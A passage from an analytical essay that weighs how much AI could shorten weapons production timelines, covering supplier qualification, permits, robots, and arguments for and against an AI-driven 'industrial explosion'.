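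Removing duplicate work is a safer way for officials to save time. 3D Printing Industry's *America Makes selects 25 suppliers for $10.5M metal AM qualification program* reports that a Pentagon-funded programme is giving 25 suppliers of printed metal parts the same training and audit. If every military service accepted the result, a supplier would not have to prove the same process several times.

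New motor makers face a similar barrier. According to *Slow Burn*, missile analyst Hoffmann's survey of the industry, whether these firms increase the supply depends on how soon their motors qualify. A government at war could accept the risk and use motors with less testing. In the missile example, if officials had invoked the powers at once, skipping qualification entirely would save only six months, because production would then have to wait for the factory.

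### What AI could shorten

Rocket companies can already produce a new design quickly. Ursa Major, an American start-up, said it had taken a motor from scratch to a test in four months (Losey, 2024, *Ursa Major tests long-range rocket motor for Army as firm eyes growth*). In July 2026 it reported firing another prototype and said its modular production method reduced tooling costs and lead times (Ursa Major, 2026). These are the company's own claims, and it has not said that either result depended on AI. If four months is already achievable, AI can save at most four months on a first design, though it might save more by finding a better design before the expensive tests begin.

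AI could also draft permit documents. This would help most under ordinary procedure, where cutting an impact statement from 24 months to 12 would shorten the longest missile case by a year. The law would still have to allow time for public comment and for officials to read the statement. Under emergency powers, permits and construction together finish before qualification does, so faster paperwork would save no time.

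AI would help qualification more if it could predict failures, choose the most informative tests and assemble the evidence. The Pentagon has begun a project with industry and universities to use AI to work with old drawings, judge whether a part can be manufactured, and organize inspection records. NCMS, a manufacturing research consortium, lists these as objectives but does not report any time saved. An executive quoted in *Takeaways From MILAM 2026* said only that AI "could help shrink the evaluation timeline" for deciding which parts to print.

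There is even less evidence on supplier scheduling. Xometry's *Aerospace & Defense Leaders Prioritize AI-Enabled Sourcing to Strengthen Domestic Supply Chains* (2026) found that 85 per cent of aerospace and defence leaders were prioritising AI tools for finding suppliers. However, Xometry sells such a service, and the survey measured intentions rather than results. A good tool might find a workshop with idle machines, but it could not find approved drone motors if none had been made.

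Robots already work in some arms plants, and their use at Camden will be a test of how much they speed up production. They could shorten the ramp-up by reducing the number of people who need training, but ordering, installing and adjusting them adds work before a plant produces anything.

In the missile example, AI would have to shorten more than one step at once to save much time. With emergency powers already in use, halving construction time alone would save nothing, and halving qualification time alone would save six months. Halving both would save 12 to 18 months, but reaching full output would still take 20 to 39 months.

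### The argument for an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect much larger gains. In *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay for the research group Forethought, they argue that physical production could accelerate in stages once AI can do nearly all mental work. First, AI would give each human worker expert instructions and reorganize factories around the workers. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories, perhaps doubling their number about once a year at first. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

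Doubling every year is fast by industrial standards, but a tenfold increase would still take 3.3 years. The first robot factories would also need land, electricity and machines made by the existing economy.

*AI 2027*, the scenario in which a president hands rival firms' computing power to the leading laboratory, gives a bolder timeline. In it, superhuman AI designs robots in 2028, and special economic zones remove the usual red tape. The scenario starts from the million or so cars that American factories make each month, suggests that converting a tenth of those plants might yield 100,000 robots a month, and projects a million robots of various kinds a month by mid-2028. It identifies buying, making and shipping equipment as the bottleneck.

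The wartime record only partly supports this. Car companies brought valuable experience to aircraft production, but they used many new plants, and Willow Run took about a year and a half to finish its first bomber. Robots also need motors, batteries, sensors and chips. American drone makers could not get these parts quickly enough in 2026, and a zone without red tape would not supply them.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object more generally that people and institutions adopt a powerful technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that much of the knowledge needed to use it comes only from real-world experience. Weapons qualification fits this description well, although a government that feared defeat might tolerate more mistakes than a hospital or an airline.

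Davidson and Hadshar could answer that people designed and managed the projects in both examples, and that an AI able to supervise thousands of tests and suppliers at once might not repeat their delays. Ukraine has also shown that output can grow very quickly where parts are plentiful. It expects to make 10 million drones in 2026, according to AviationPros, and Roblin attributes the scale of Ukrainian and Russian production to cheap Chinese components. That growth did not require superhuman AI, which suggests that a country with both plentiful parts and such an AI might do better still. But no published case shows AI taking a weapon from design to volume production faster than a capable human team.

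AI may save more time by choosing a different weapon than by speeding up production of the same one. An AI system with data on which motors, chips and machine tools were available could design a weapon that used them, much as Germany chose a floating gas terminal because it could charter a ship. If emergency powers are used immediately, the drone in these examples reaches full output 22 to 35 months before the missile, which is more time than those powers save on the missile. But a cheap drone can't replace a missile against some targets, including incoming ballistic missiles.
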